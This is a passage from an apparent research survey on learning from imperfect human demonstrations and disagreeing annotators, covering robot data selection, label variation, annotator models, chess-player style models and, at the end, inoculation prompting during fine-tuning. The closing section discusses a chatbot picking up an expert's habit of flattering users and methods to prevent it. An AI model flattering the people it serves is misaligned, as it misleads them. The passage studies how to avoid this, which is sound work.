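No method significantly outperformed training on all the data, on this task or the others. A useful gain is still possible, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for CUPID's best result runs from 1.5 points below training on all the data to 6.1 points above it. Square may also be a poor task for detecting a gain, because Agia and colleagues had already found that removing almost any demonstration from it made the robot worse. On a harder two-arm task, they got better results with less than a third of the data, but Xu and colleagues did not run CUPID on that task.

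Keeping the shortest demonstrations worked about as well as CUPID, which took 36 hours of GPU time to score the data. Skilled operators tend to be quick. Of the 75 shortest demonstrations, 60 came from the most skilled operators and 3 from the least skilled. Selecting for variety favoured the least skilled operators, taking 51 demonstrations from them and 2 from the most skilled. One published smoothness score measured almost entirely length. But length is a crude guide to skill, and would penalise a careful operator in a task where care matters.

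The choice of test can also create an apparent gain. Xu and colleagues first recorded each policy's best result from any point in training, with 50 attempts at each point. By this measure, keeping only the shortest 75 per cent of demonstrations raised success from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent. When they tested only the final version of the same policies, with 200 attempts, success was 80.5 per cent with the full data and 79.5 per cent with the shortest demonstrations. The best of many noisy results is likely to be partly luck, so gains measured this way need checking with new attempts.

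### Critiques in words

A single score measures how good a demonstration is but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. If an operator always stops the gripper too far to the left, a low score makes the learner ignore the whole demonstration, including the parts done well. In a written critique, a reviewer could explain that the approach was good but the gripper should stop farther to the right.

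Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, train policies with critiques of this kind. Each one describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how to correct the movement. The researchers first fine-tune a language model to predict the critique from a situation and an action. They then train the policy on expert demonstrations, with an extra loss:

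$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \ell(\hat a) - \ell(a^E)\big)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the policy's action, $a^E$ is the expert's, and $\ell(a)$ is the negative average log probability of the words in the expert's critique, given action $a$. The loss is positive when the policy's action would make that critique less likely than the expert's action would. Poor demonstrations help indirectly, because the language model needs them to learn what separates a good action from a bad one. On eight simulated tasks, including parking a car and inserting a peg, this method consistently outperformed earlier ones that reduce quality to a number.

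A program, rather than people, generated the critiques by computing features such as the distance to an object and choosing matching phrases from a list. Whoever wrote the rules had therefore already decided what good behaviour looks like in each task. The method also needs demonstrations already marked as expert, so it does not identify who is skilled, but it can make more use of that information than weighting can.

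Critiques can also help demonstrators improve. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) describes a system that assesses each recording as soon as an operator finishes it, partly by comparing it with expert examples, and tells the operator in plain language what to improve. The operator can then correct a bad habit before it reaches the training data.

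## When expert disagreement is judgement and not error

Majority votes and skill estimates both treat disagreement with the consensus as the annotator's error. That makes sense if every question has one right answer, but models also learn from judgements that may not have one, such as whether a comment is offensive, which of two jokes is funnier, or whether a statement follows from a vaguely worded passage. Researchers call it human label variation when annotators have valid reasons for labelling the same item differently.

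### What a majority label erases

People who know more about a subject can be a small minority of annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, cite a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and chose different labels than graduate students did. Few such people work on crowdsourcing platforms, so the other annotators would almost always outvote them, and hiring more workers from the same platform would not change their share of the vote.

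Similar disagreement occurs outside politics and manners. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes it in medical image classification. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues report that up to a third of expert annotators disagree about an average example in tasks such as diagnosis and spotting misinformation.

Majority voting can also produce labels that are less consistent than the annotators who voted. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues imagine two sentences that contain the same phrase but are judged by different groups of annotators. Most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other do not, so the majority labels contradict each other even if every annotator was consistent.

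Mixing experts' approaches can do harm when the parts of each approach depend on one another. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital start a blood-pressure drug at the full dose and phone the patient three days later to ask about dizziness. The other half start at a quarter of the dose and see the patient after a month. Both approaches work. But if a model learns the dose and the follow-up as separate decisions, and samples each in proportion to how often the doctors choose it, a quarter of its patients will get the full dose and no contact for a month, which none of the doctors would do. The choice between the two approaches is a matter of style, but each is safe only as a whole. A model could avoid the dangerous combination by imitating one doctor at a time, or by taking the dose into account when it chooses the follow-up.

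### Why one answer may still be right

Some disagreement is error, so a method that preserves every dissenting label also preserves erroneous ones. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrative mistakes among the causes of such error, and contrasts these with disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience.

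A deployed system has to settle on one action in each case, such as whether to remove a post or what dose to give a patient. An organisation may therefore want a single standard, even on a question where reasonable people differ. It can write detailed rules and ask annotators to apply them regardless of their own opinions, an approach that *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) calls prescriptive. Under this approach, an annotator who ignores the rules on principle has still failed at the task.

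However, a system that must give one answer can still learn the experts' views separately and combine them when it makes a decision, rather than merging their labels at the start. Its designers still have to decide which dissenting labels are worth learning.

### Asking the same person twice

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one label each from anonymous annotators is not enough to tell why they disagree. Suppose half of them choose answer A and half choose answer B. They may be in two camps with firm views, they may all be undecided and choosing at random, or they may all think the answers are equally good and pick one only because the form has no option for a tie. All three situations give the same 50/50 split, however many labels one collects.

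Repeated judgements separate the firm views from the random choices. Score the two answers as $+1$ and $-1$. Let $m$ be one person's average answer over many repetitions, $\mu$ the average of $m$ across people, and $\tau$ its variance across people. For two different people, the product of their answers averages $\mu^2$. For one person asked twice, it averages $\mu^2 + \tau$. Answers differ when the product is $-1$, so the probabilities of disagreement are

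$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

and the gap between them is $\tau/2$, the stable part of the disagreement.

If 60 per cent of annotators accept a post and 40 per cent object, two annotators disagree $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48$ per cent of the time. If annotators also contradict themselves 48 per cent of the time, all the disagreement is random. If they contradict themselves 12 per cent of the time, three-quarters of it is stable. Measuring how many annotators have no preference also requires letting them abstain.

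The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their underlying view. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes a mistake look like a considered judgement. Asking the same person twice also cannot separate expertise from personal bias, since both are stable.

Data on repeated judgements are rare, and some of them suggest that people's interpretations are not very stable. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective 250 texts were and later rated them again. Their ratings had little correlation in the first round but a correlation of 0.68 in the second. This was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first ratings, so much of the original disagreement did not come from firm personal standards.

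In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each. The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Cohen's kappa between sessions, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the boundaries but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for the labels. One expert is weak evidence about experts in general, but unfamiliarity with the labels cannot explain the inconsistency, because the expert had devised them.

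### Explanations and second thoughts

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) also recorded annotators' reasons for their labels and whether they still accepted those reasons later. It used 500 MNLI items on which earlier annotators had disagreed about whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither.

1. Four annotators gave each item one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation.
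2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item without names, including their own. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgements.

A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accept their own explanation. A stricter test, peer validation, keeps a label-explanation pair only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. The table shows what remained after each test. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

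| Pairs included | Number of pairs | Different labels, summed over items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their own author | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by peers | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

Annotators later judged 129 of their own 878 labels to be errors, about 15 per cent. Removing these labels reduced the average number per item only from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation was not error of this kind. Agreement rose further under peer validation, but that rise is less informative, since removing labels that other people reject is bound to increase agreement.

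Peers can also accept a mistake that the annotator who made it would withdraw. In one item, the passage says a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the passage mentions cents and not dollars, but later rejected that reasoning, presumably because the passage gives only the lowest price. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning.

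Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested ways of finding the errors automatically. When they ranked labels by how few of the four annotators chose them, 42 of the 100 most suspicious labels were errors. Choosing at random would have found about 15, so an unpopular label is more likely than others to be wrong. But the annotators stood by the other 58, so deleting unpopular labels would have removed fewer mistakes than considered judgements. Counting peers' judgements of the explanations found 47 errors, and GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, found 46.

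The definition of error misses mistakes that annotators still believe are correct. Annotators also saw one another's reasons in the second round, so they may have changed their minds because of a good argument or because they saw that they were outnumbered.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgements to find out whether the annotators were aiming at one shared truth or several. They modelled the log-odds that judge $k$ accepts annotator $i$'s label for item $j$ as

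$$\alpha + u_i^{\text{author}} + u_k^{\text{judge}} + u_j^{\text{item}} + u_{ik}^{\text{pair}}$$

The standard deviations were 0.13 for authors, 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items and 0.48 for pairs. The pair term means that some people consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that the dataset fits individual truths better than a shared one.

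The figures support this only in part. Chew and colleagues propose that the sign of individual truths is much more variation among authors and pairs than among items, but here there is much less. The large variation among judges may mostly show that some of the four were stricter than others. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they share a misleading shortcut, or because both are experts and the others are novices.

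Explanations are expensive to collect, and most existing datasets lack them. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead uses records of which subpopulation each annotator belongs to. It estimates annotators' competence, as Dawid and Skene did, but keeps systematic disagreement between groups. This can work on older data if someone recorded the relevant groups.

### Ten annotators and one post

An invented example illustrates the effects of the main ways of combining labels. A post on a local forum reads "Saving you a seat at the lake". Six of ten annotators read it as a friendly invitation and mark it acceptable. The other four live nearby and know that a gang drowned a rival in the lake last summer, so they read it as a threat and mark it unacceptable.

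A majority vote labels the post acceptable, so a model trained on that label learns nothing about the objection. Weighting by estimated skill could make this worse, because repeated objections of this kind would reduce the weight given to the four who objected.

A soft label keeps the proportions. The model trains on a target of 60 per cent "acceptable" and 40 per cent "objectionable", so it learns to predict that split. The platform still needs a threshold for removal, and the post stays up if that threshold is 50 per cent but comes down if it is 30 per cent. Because a soft label does not record who objected, a 30 per cent threshold also removes a post that four people out of ten dislike for its swearing. If the four who objected to the first post are right about what the phrase means locally, the probability that the post is a threat is close to 1, not 40 per cent.

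Gordon and colleagues define a jury as a set of annotators whom the system's operator chooses by their characteristics. If people with and without local knowledge voted as they did here, a jury of 12 would give the following results.

| Method | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Acceptable | Stays up |
| Soft label, threshold of 50% | 40% object | Stays up |
| Soft label, threshold of 30% | 40% object | Comes down |
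| Jury with 5 local members | 5 of 12 object | Stays up |
| Jury with 8 local members | 8 of 12 object | Comes down |

The jury objects to the post once it has seven local members. The ten labels don't justify giving local knowledge that many seats, so the operator has to decide that it deserves them. The advantage over a majority vote is that the operator makes this choice openly and can change it for a post about another subject.

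### Modelling each annotator

A jury can judge a new post only if the system can predict how each member would respond. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues predicted individual responses with a shared network that has a separate output for each annotator. They used 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The 18 predicted labels can then be combined by a vote.

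This method predicted the majority label better than a model trained directly on majority labels (F1 of 0.595 against 0.573). Training an entirely separate model for each annotator gave only 0.535, probably because each model saw too few examples. The predictions for different annotators also varied more when their majority was wrong (average variance of 0.170, against 0.049 when it was right), so a platform could send posts with split predictions to a human moderator. On a second dataset, labelled for six emotions, the method did better than majority training for only two. Many annotators in that dataset had labelled few examples of any given emotion.

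Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, represent each annotator by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. If $e_s$ is the embedding of the text and $e_a$ that of the annotator, the model adds $\alpha e_a$ to its representation of the text, where

$$\alpha = (W_s e_s)\cdot(W_a e_a)$$

and the matrices $W_s$ and $W_a$ are also learned. The annotator's identity can therefore matter a lot for some texts and hardly at all for others. A second kind of embedding summarises the labels a person has given to other items.

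These embeddings helped on six of eight datasets while making the model less than 1 per cent larger. In one comparison on emotion labels, they raised accuracy from 63.0 to 70.0 per cent. Attaching the annotator's ID to the text, which had helped in Geva and colleagues' experiments, lowered it to 60.9 per cent. All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well the method would work for new annotators. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to tell whether a label is a mistake or a subjective choice, and their model learns to predict both kinds of label.

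Gordon and colleagues combined a language model with a recommender system and trained it on 107,620 comments, each with five ratings from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extremely toxic). To reach a verdict, the combined model draws many juries that fit the operator's description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages. This limits the effect of a bad prediction about any one juror.

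A standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotator's demographic groups as input reduced this error to 0.81, and adding the annotator's identity as well reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from differences between people in the same groups, which is a reason to be careful about selecting people by demographics alone.

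The researchers then asked online moderators to compose juries for a hypothetical platform. The 16 juries they could analyse changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The experiment had no independent standard of correctness, so it does not show that the new classifications were better.

Modelling thousands of people separately may be unnecessary. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, which outperformed both majority labels and models of individual annotators. *STABLEVAL* (2026) compares ways of ranking AI systems from human ratings and finds that modelling disagreement helps most when annotators differ widely and adds little when they mostly agree.

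### Imitating one annotator's reasoning

Explanations reveal more about a person's approach than labels do. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether annotators explain themselves in a recognisable way, using the VariErr data and a second dataset in which four people scored how closely two texts matched in meaning. A single explanation mostly reflects the item it is about, so they subtracted the item's content. With $x$ as the embedding of the item, scaled to length 1, and $e$ as that of the label and explanation, they used

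$$e - (e\cdot x)\,x$$

On VariErr, a classifier identified the right annotator out of four 57.3 per cent of the time from one such embedding, and 96.4 per cent of the time from the average of 50 from the same person. Accuracy with 50 remained almost perfect after the researchers removed whatever they could predict from surface features such as length, so the signal is probably more than writing style. They describe recurring differences in how people check evidence and handle uncertainty.

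They then trained small language models to imitate each annotator. Their method, CAPO, starts from a model fine-tuned on one annotator's answers. It then trains the model to prefer that person's answer $z^+$ to another annotator's answer $z^-$ for the same item, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(z^+)-r(z^-)]\big)$$

where $r$ is the change in an answer's log probability since the fine-tuning. In VariErr, both answers have the same label, so the model has to learn from the explanations. The table gives results for Qwen3, a model with 4 billion parameters. A larger model acted as judge and tried to pick the intended annotator from four, so guessing would give 25 per cent.

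| Method | Label matches the annotator, VariErr (%) | Judge picks the right annotator, VariErr (%) | Judge picks the right annotator, second dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's ID only | 47.2 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Profile and 50 examples in the prompt | 54.5 | 28.2 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8 | 30.0 | 51.2 |
| Fine-tuning and CAPO | 62.7 | 32.8 | 56.0 |

CAPO made the imitations easier to recognise without making their labels more accurate. Its loss rewards whatever sets one annotator apart, whether that is a recurring error or a perceptive reading. The evidence comes from only four annotators per dataset, each with hundreds of training examples.

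### Looking for labels that nobody would defend

Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, try to remove errors without removing minority views. They call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. In their test, called "label-in-a-haystack", they show a language model several labelled examples and ask it to label one of them again. If the model gives a different label, even though it could copy the original from its prompt, they treat the original as suspect and can replace it with the model's label.

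In a test of GPT-4o on emotion labels for tweets, six of the researchers' colleagues, all men in their twenties, judged 42 of 60 labels that the model had copied to be reasonable, compared with 12 of 39 that it had failed to copy. They preferred the model's replacement in 31 of those 39 cases. The models also copied different annotators' labels at similar rates, even when those annotators often disagreed. They failed to copy combined labels more often than individual ones, which fits the argument that combining people's answers can produce a label that none of them would defend.

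The benefit for training is less clear. A small model's F1 rose from 0.689 to 0.692 when the researchers corrected the whole emotion dataset, but fell to 0.680 when they corrected only the training data. The small gain may therefore mean only that the corrected test labels were easier to predict.

The method also depends on the language model's prior knowledge. It is designed to accept an unusual label if the model rates it plausible enough, but the model may lack the knowledge that justifies the label. A model with no information about the drowning might well replace the four local annotators' labels and keep the other six.

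## Separating playing strength from personal style in chess and Go

When people disagree about a chess move, there are independent ways to check who is right. Regular players have ratings based only on their results, and an engine, a program that plays far better than any human, can score every legal move. Many players also leave thousands of recorded games, enough to show their habits. Players' reasons are hidden from the model less often than doctors' reasons are, because the model is given the same board the players see, though it may not be given what a player expects of a particular opponent. Most of this is true of Go as well.

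A rating measures strength without regard to how a person plays. On the Elo scale, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. (Lichess uses a related system.) An attacking player and a cautious one with the same rating are about equally strong overall. So if a model already has the rating, and adding the player's identity still improves its predictions, the improvement should come from something other than overall strength.

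### Rating as an input

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Their design comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, but they predict the move a person made instead of the best move. Each network was most accurate for players at one level and less accurate for weaker or stronger players.

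Separate networks cannot learn from one another's games. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network for all levels, which has a learned embedding for each of 11 rating bands. For Maia-3, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, replaced the bands with a continuous scale. The network learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and mixes them for any rating $k$ in between:

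$$e_k = \Big(1-\frac{k}{5000}\Big)\,e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

The usual measure of these models is move matching, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. On 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes, Maia-3 scored 57.1 per cent, Maia-2 52.0 and the original Maia 51.6. Maia-3 also takes the previous seven positions as input, which the earlier versions did not, and Monroe and colleagues found that this helps substantially, so better handling of ratings does not explain all of the improvement. No model could score 100 per cent, because people do not always play the same move in the same position.

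Giving the model each player's rating undoes part of the mixing in ordinary behaviour cloning. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of players castle and 30 per cent lose a piece. Suppose half of them are rated about 1200 and castle 50 per cent of the time, while the other half are rated about 2000 and castle 90 per cent of the time. If we set the rating to 2000, the model castles 90 per cent of the time instead of 70. It still blunders as often as the 2000-rated players do, and it would copy any mistake strong players share.

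### Models of individual players

McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Maia separately for each of 400 Lichess players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, gives the gain as 4 to 5 percentage points of move matching for players with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the tuned model was often worse than the original. It takes about 1,000 hours to play 5,000 games, and fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have done so, according to Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. Their own method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games:

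1. Choose very active players from every rating band as prototypes. Give each one an embedding, which starts as a copy of the band's, and train Maia-2 on their games.
2. For a new player, use a second network to find the prototypes who play most similarly, and average their embeddings.
3. Adjust only this new embedding to predict the player's moves, and leave the rest of the model fixed.

With 20 games per player, this raised move matching from 51.46 to 53.22 per cent. With 500 games it reached 53.65 per cent, so the first 20 games produced most of the gain. Fitting an embedding directly to 20 games, without the prototypes, gave only 51.89 per cent.

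Some of the gain probably comes from capturing strength rather than style. Maia-2 treats all players rated above 2000 alike, so an embedding can help just by representing a player's strength more precisely. When Tang and colleagues plotted the starting embeddings of new players, the points lay roughly along a line from weaker to stronger players.

### Recognising players by their moves

Stylometry, the identification of authors from their writing, also works on chess players. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the main result, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues published in 2021. A network converts each game into a list of numbers and averages the lists over a player's games. It identifies an unknown player from 100 games by finding the known player with the closest average. It picked the right player from 2,844 amateurs 98 per cent of the time, and 85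 per cent of the time when the researchers left out the first 15 moves of each game, so favourite openings are only part of the explanation.

Maia4All's matching network picked the right player out of 1,100 with 89 per cent accuracy from about 20 games, although it had trained on other games by the same people. Strength alone could not identify people this well, because many candidates have similar ratings. A single game also gives only a rough idea of strength. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) used simple word-sequence models to sort games into seven rating groups by their first 16 half-moves, and the models were right 31.7 per cent of the time.

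The strongest players are harder to tell apart. Without the opening moves, the 2021 network correctly identified top-ranked players only 31 per cent of the time. It had trained on amateurs, but a network trained on top players did no better, at 27 per cent. The second network had far fewer players to learn from, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it fits the idea that strong players differ less because they more often find the best move.

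A habit can make a player recognisable whether or not it weakens their play. A player who always brings out the same bishop first may be as easy to recognise as one who keeps overlooking the same kind of checkmate. An engine can help separate harmless style from personal bias by comparing the player's preferred move with the alternatives. The habit is harmless style if the move is as good as the alternatives, and a personal bias if it regularly lowers the engine's evaluation by half a pawn.

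### MATILDA

Carlson's model, MATILDA, predicts a move in stages, which makes it possible to measure what each kind of information adds.

1. Maia-3, which stays frozen, reads the position, the recent moves and both ratings, and gives every legal move a probability. Its 16 most probable moves become the candidates. Even above a rating of 3000, these include the move the person played 99.7 per cent of the time.
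2. Stockfish scores each candidate. The scores show, for instance, how much worse a move is than the best one.
3. A small network compares the candidates and gives each a correction $\delta_i$, which changes its probability:

$$p(a_i \mid s) \propto p_{\text{Maia}}(a_i \mid s)\, e^{\delta_i}$$

4. A vector of 32 numbers for each player adjusts the corrections to that player's habits. Carlson trains these vectors last, with everything else fixed.

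All corrections start at zero, so MATILDA is identical to Maia-3 before training. Suppose Maia-3 gives 50 per cent to a natural move that loses a piece, 20 per cent to a quiet defence and 30 per cent to everything else. Corrections of $-1.5$ to the first move and $0.5$ to the second change their probabilities to 15 and 44 per cent.

For blitz players rated above 3000, the first three stages raised move matching from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent, and the player vector added 0.2 points. The next table also includes slower "rapid" games and shows how much the log loss fell at each level.

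| Rating | Reduction from the correction (%) | Further reduction from the player vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 2600–2700 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 2700–2800 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 2800–2900 | 4.26 | 0.47 |
| 2900–3000 | 11.95 | 1.46 |
| Above 3000 | 21.91 | 1.12 |

The jump at 2800 is partly due to the set-up. Stockfish scored all the positions of players above 2800, but for players below that level it scored only the small share that came from rapid games. The table therefore can't show whether engine scores would help to predict weaker players.

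Carlson also trained two smaller versions that differed only in whether they received engine scores. For players rated above 3000, the scores reduced the log loss by 9.6 per cent, while the version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5 per cent. This seems to be because very strong players check their first ideas by calculation. When Maia-3's top prediction was at least a pawn worse than the best candidate, these players avoided it 83 per cent of the time.

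The correction makes MATILDA better at predicting the skill that strong players share with Stockfish, but slightly worse at predicting their departures from it. Among players above 2800, its log loss was 34.5 per cent lower than Maia-3's when the person played Stockfish's first choice, but 3.8 per cent higher when the person played something else. The player vector made up a little of this shortfall, with a gain of 0.74 per cent on those departures.

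Cheating could also produce this pattern. Carlson removed engine accounts and known cheats, which made up between 76 and 98 per cent of the raw records above 3000, but any that remained would exaggerate the value of the engine scores. Cheating is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because a version of the experiment in Go also found an improvement in games from 2014–15, before engines could beat top professionals. Scores from KataGo, a strong Go engine, improved predictions of professionals' moves by 1.8 per cent for those games and by 2.2 per cent for games from 2025.

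### What the player vector contains

To test whether the vector encodes strength, Carlson used linear regression to predict players' average ratings from it. The regression explained only 12% of the variation in ratings for club players ($R^2 = 0.12$) and 16% for players above 2500 ($R^2 = 0.16$), so the vectors contain little information about ratings. The design encourages this, because Maia-3 already receives the rating and repeating it in the vector would add little.

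When a new player's vector started at zero, predictions of their moves began to improve after about 60 moves, or two games. Starting from the average vector of players with similar ratings, an idea borrowed from Maia4All, improved predictions immediately but also raised $R^2$ to 0.48.

However, even when $R^2$ is low, the vector can contain weaknesses as well as harmless style. Two players rated 1800 may have opposite weaknesses, one in the opening and the other in the endgame. The vector can record both weaknesses without revealing the rating, and a linear regression would also miss nonlinear traces of strength. Style in Carlson's sense is therefore everything particular to a player that a single rating leaves out, including personal biases.

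Much of the personal style the vector captures seems to be a preference for certain openings. The vector improved predictions most in the first ten half-moves, by 1.35 per cent, and it helped more with castling and quiet pawn moves than with checks. It made predictions slightly worse when players had less than ten seconds left.

In Go, player vectors added nothing measurable. Carlson concludes that style in Go does not separate from strength under this test. But the training data averaged only seven or eight games per amateur and three per professional, which may have been too few to learn what distinguishes one player from another.

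### Predicting a player and playing well

All these models try to predict the player's moves, including mistakes, so making a model play better can make it predict worse. Maia's developers found that tree search, in which a program works through possible replies, made Maia worse at predicting people, although it is important for strong play. Engine scores help MATILDA predict moves because players rated above 2800 find so many of the good ones.

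To keep a player's style and remove the errors, one could use the engine as a filter instead. Suppose a player model gives 40 per cent to a blunder, and 45 and 15 per cent to two equally good moves. If the program discards every move that loses more than a fifth of a pawn by the engine's evaluation and rescales the rest, the good moves get 75 and 25 per cent, which preserves the player's three-to-one preference between them. KataGo can do something similar in Go by blending a network that imitates people into its search.

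Move matching may also miss part of what people mean by style. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted Maia-2 embeddings to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Mikhail Tal. This raised average move matching only from 45.0 to 45.5 per cent, and adding tree search lowered it to 26.3 per cent. They also compared the overall pattern of board changes in the model's moves and the player's games, using a distance that is 0 for identical patterns. Search reduced this distance from 0.141 to 0.101, but Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that it may simply have smoothed the pattern. Calling the model with search a better imitation would require stronger evidence, because it matches so few of the players' actual moves.

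### Does style exist apart from strength?

Anatoly Karpov, a former world chess champion, claimed that he had no style and only looked for the best move. On this view, style consists of a player's remaining imperfections. The opposing view is that many positions have several good moves, and style is a consistent way of choosing among them.

Frisoni and colleagues surveyed 50 people, mostly strong players at an international university tournament, about style in chess. Of the respondents, 92 per cent said that style exists and 80 per cent agreed that professionals are recognisable from their moves, but only 61 per cent agreed that a modern elite grandmaster still has a dominant style. When respondents labelled the styles of ten current grandmasters, for example as attacking or positional, they largely agreed on only four. Asked what makes a player recognisable, 88 per cent chose a tendency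 to attack or defend, but only 36 per cent chose preferences between equally good moves. So many of them seem to have had in mind something broader than choices that don't affect playing strength. Seventy per cent thought style would lose its meaning if chess were completely solved.

The same paper provides more direct evidence from ten copies of a small chess language model, each fine-tuned on the games of one of these grandmasters. On new games, a copy matched its own grandmaster's moves 48.3 per cent of the time on average, while copies trained on the other nine matched them 46.6 per cent of the time. The grandmaster's own copy did better for nine of the ten players. All ten grandmasters are among the best in the world, so differences in strength probably explain little of this gap. The copies also gave their own grandmasters' moves higher probabilities than the other copies did in the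 middlegame and endgame, where memorised openings matter less. Top grandmasters therefore still have individual habits, but these have only a small effect on any one move.

The researchers then joined five of the copies into one model, Mixture of Masters, with a learned router that chooses two of them at each step. The mixture scored better against Stockfish than similar models whose parts had trained on random portions of the same games. The researchers conclude that keeping the players' styles separate improves play, but part of the mixture's advantage may come from following the rules more reliably. In the main comparison, models could make illegal moves, and a single one lost the game. For the five copies in the mixture, preventing illegal moves added 11 to 15 points to a score out of 100 against Stockfish's weakest setting, about as much as the mixture gained over the original model.

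### Ratings above the data

Maia-3 accepts any rating up to 5000, but asking for a superhuman rating may not produce superhuman play. Its training data put all games above 2600 into one group, with no more games than any 100-point band below. When Carlson raised the ratings in three fixed positions, the probability of the top move in one of them fell from 0.65 to 0.27 at a rating of 3200. The data give no basis for this change, because nothing in that group separates a 2700-rated player from a 3200-rated one. Maia-3 also matched fewer moves at higher ratings, with 62.9 per cent for players rated 2700 to 2800 and 59.8 per cent for those rated 2900 to 3000.

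The formula produces an embedding for a rating of 4000, but the training data contains no games by players with that rating. A rating input can make the network imitate the strongest players in the data. Playing better than them requires another method, such as averaging out their errors or training by self-play.

### Tasks without ratings or engines

Few professions have anything like a chess rating. Doctors don't compete by treating the same patient, and one with worse results may simply have sicker patients. Readers can rate writers, but their ratings mix quality with style, as when crowd workers mistook ChatGPT's confident manner for competence. Without an independent measure of skill, a vector representing each person has to combine skill and style.

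Tang and colleagues tested their method on writing, using 100 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, as prototypes. After tuning on 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a new author, a language model predicted that author's text slightly better with the prototypes than without them. Its perplexity, which measures the uncertainty of its predictions, was 16.5 instead of 16.8. The method can therefore learn an author's style from little text, but it doesn't measure how well the author writes.

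Medicine also has no equivalent of a chess engine to evaluate decisions. A vector for the doctor who gives patients over seventy a lower dose would record that habit accurately, but it would not show whether the habit is a bias.

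## Keeping unwanted habits out of a model during fine-tuning

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on 5,000 answers from an expert who explains tax law clearly but begins every answer by flattering the person who asked. The company knows about the flattery and doesn't want the chatbot to learn it. Discarding the affected answers would leave none, and a vote among them would keep the flattery. Rewriting the answers would cost money and might damage the explanations. Several recent methods instead leave the answers unchanged and alter the conditions under which the model trains on them.

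### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "flatter the user". The finished model then runs without the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with short maths problems whose worked solutions were translated into Spanish and put entirely in capitals. After fine-tuning on these solutions, GPT-4.1 used Spanish and capitals even on unrelated requests. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated requests in English, though it had seen no English answers during this training, but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

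They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5, a smaller open model, and tested it with two neutral prompts. The table shows how often each version displayed only one of the two habits.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals (%) | Spanish without capitals (%) | English in capitals, prompt adds "Be concise" (%) | Spanish without capitals, prompt adds "Be concise" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
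| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
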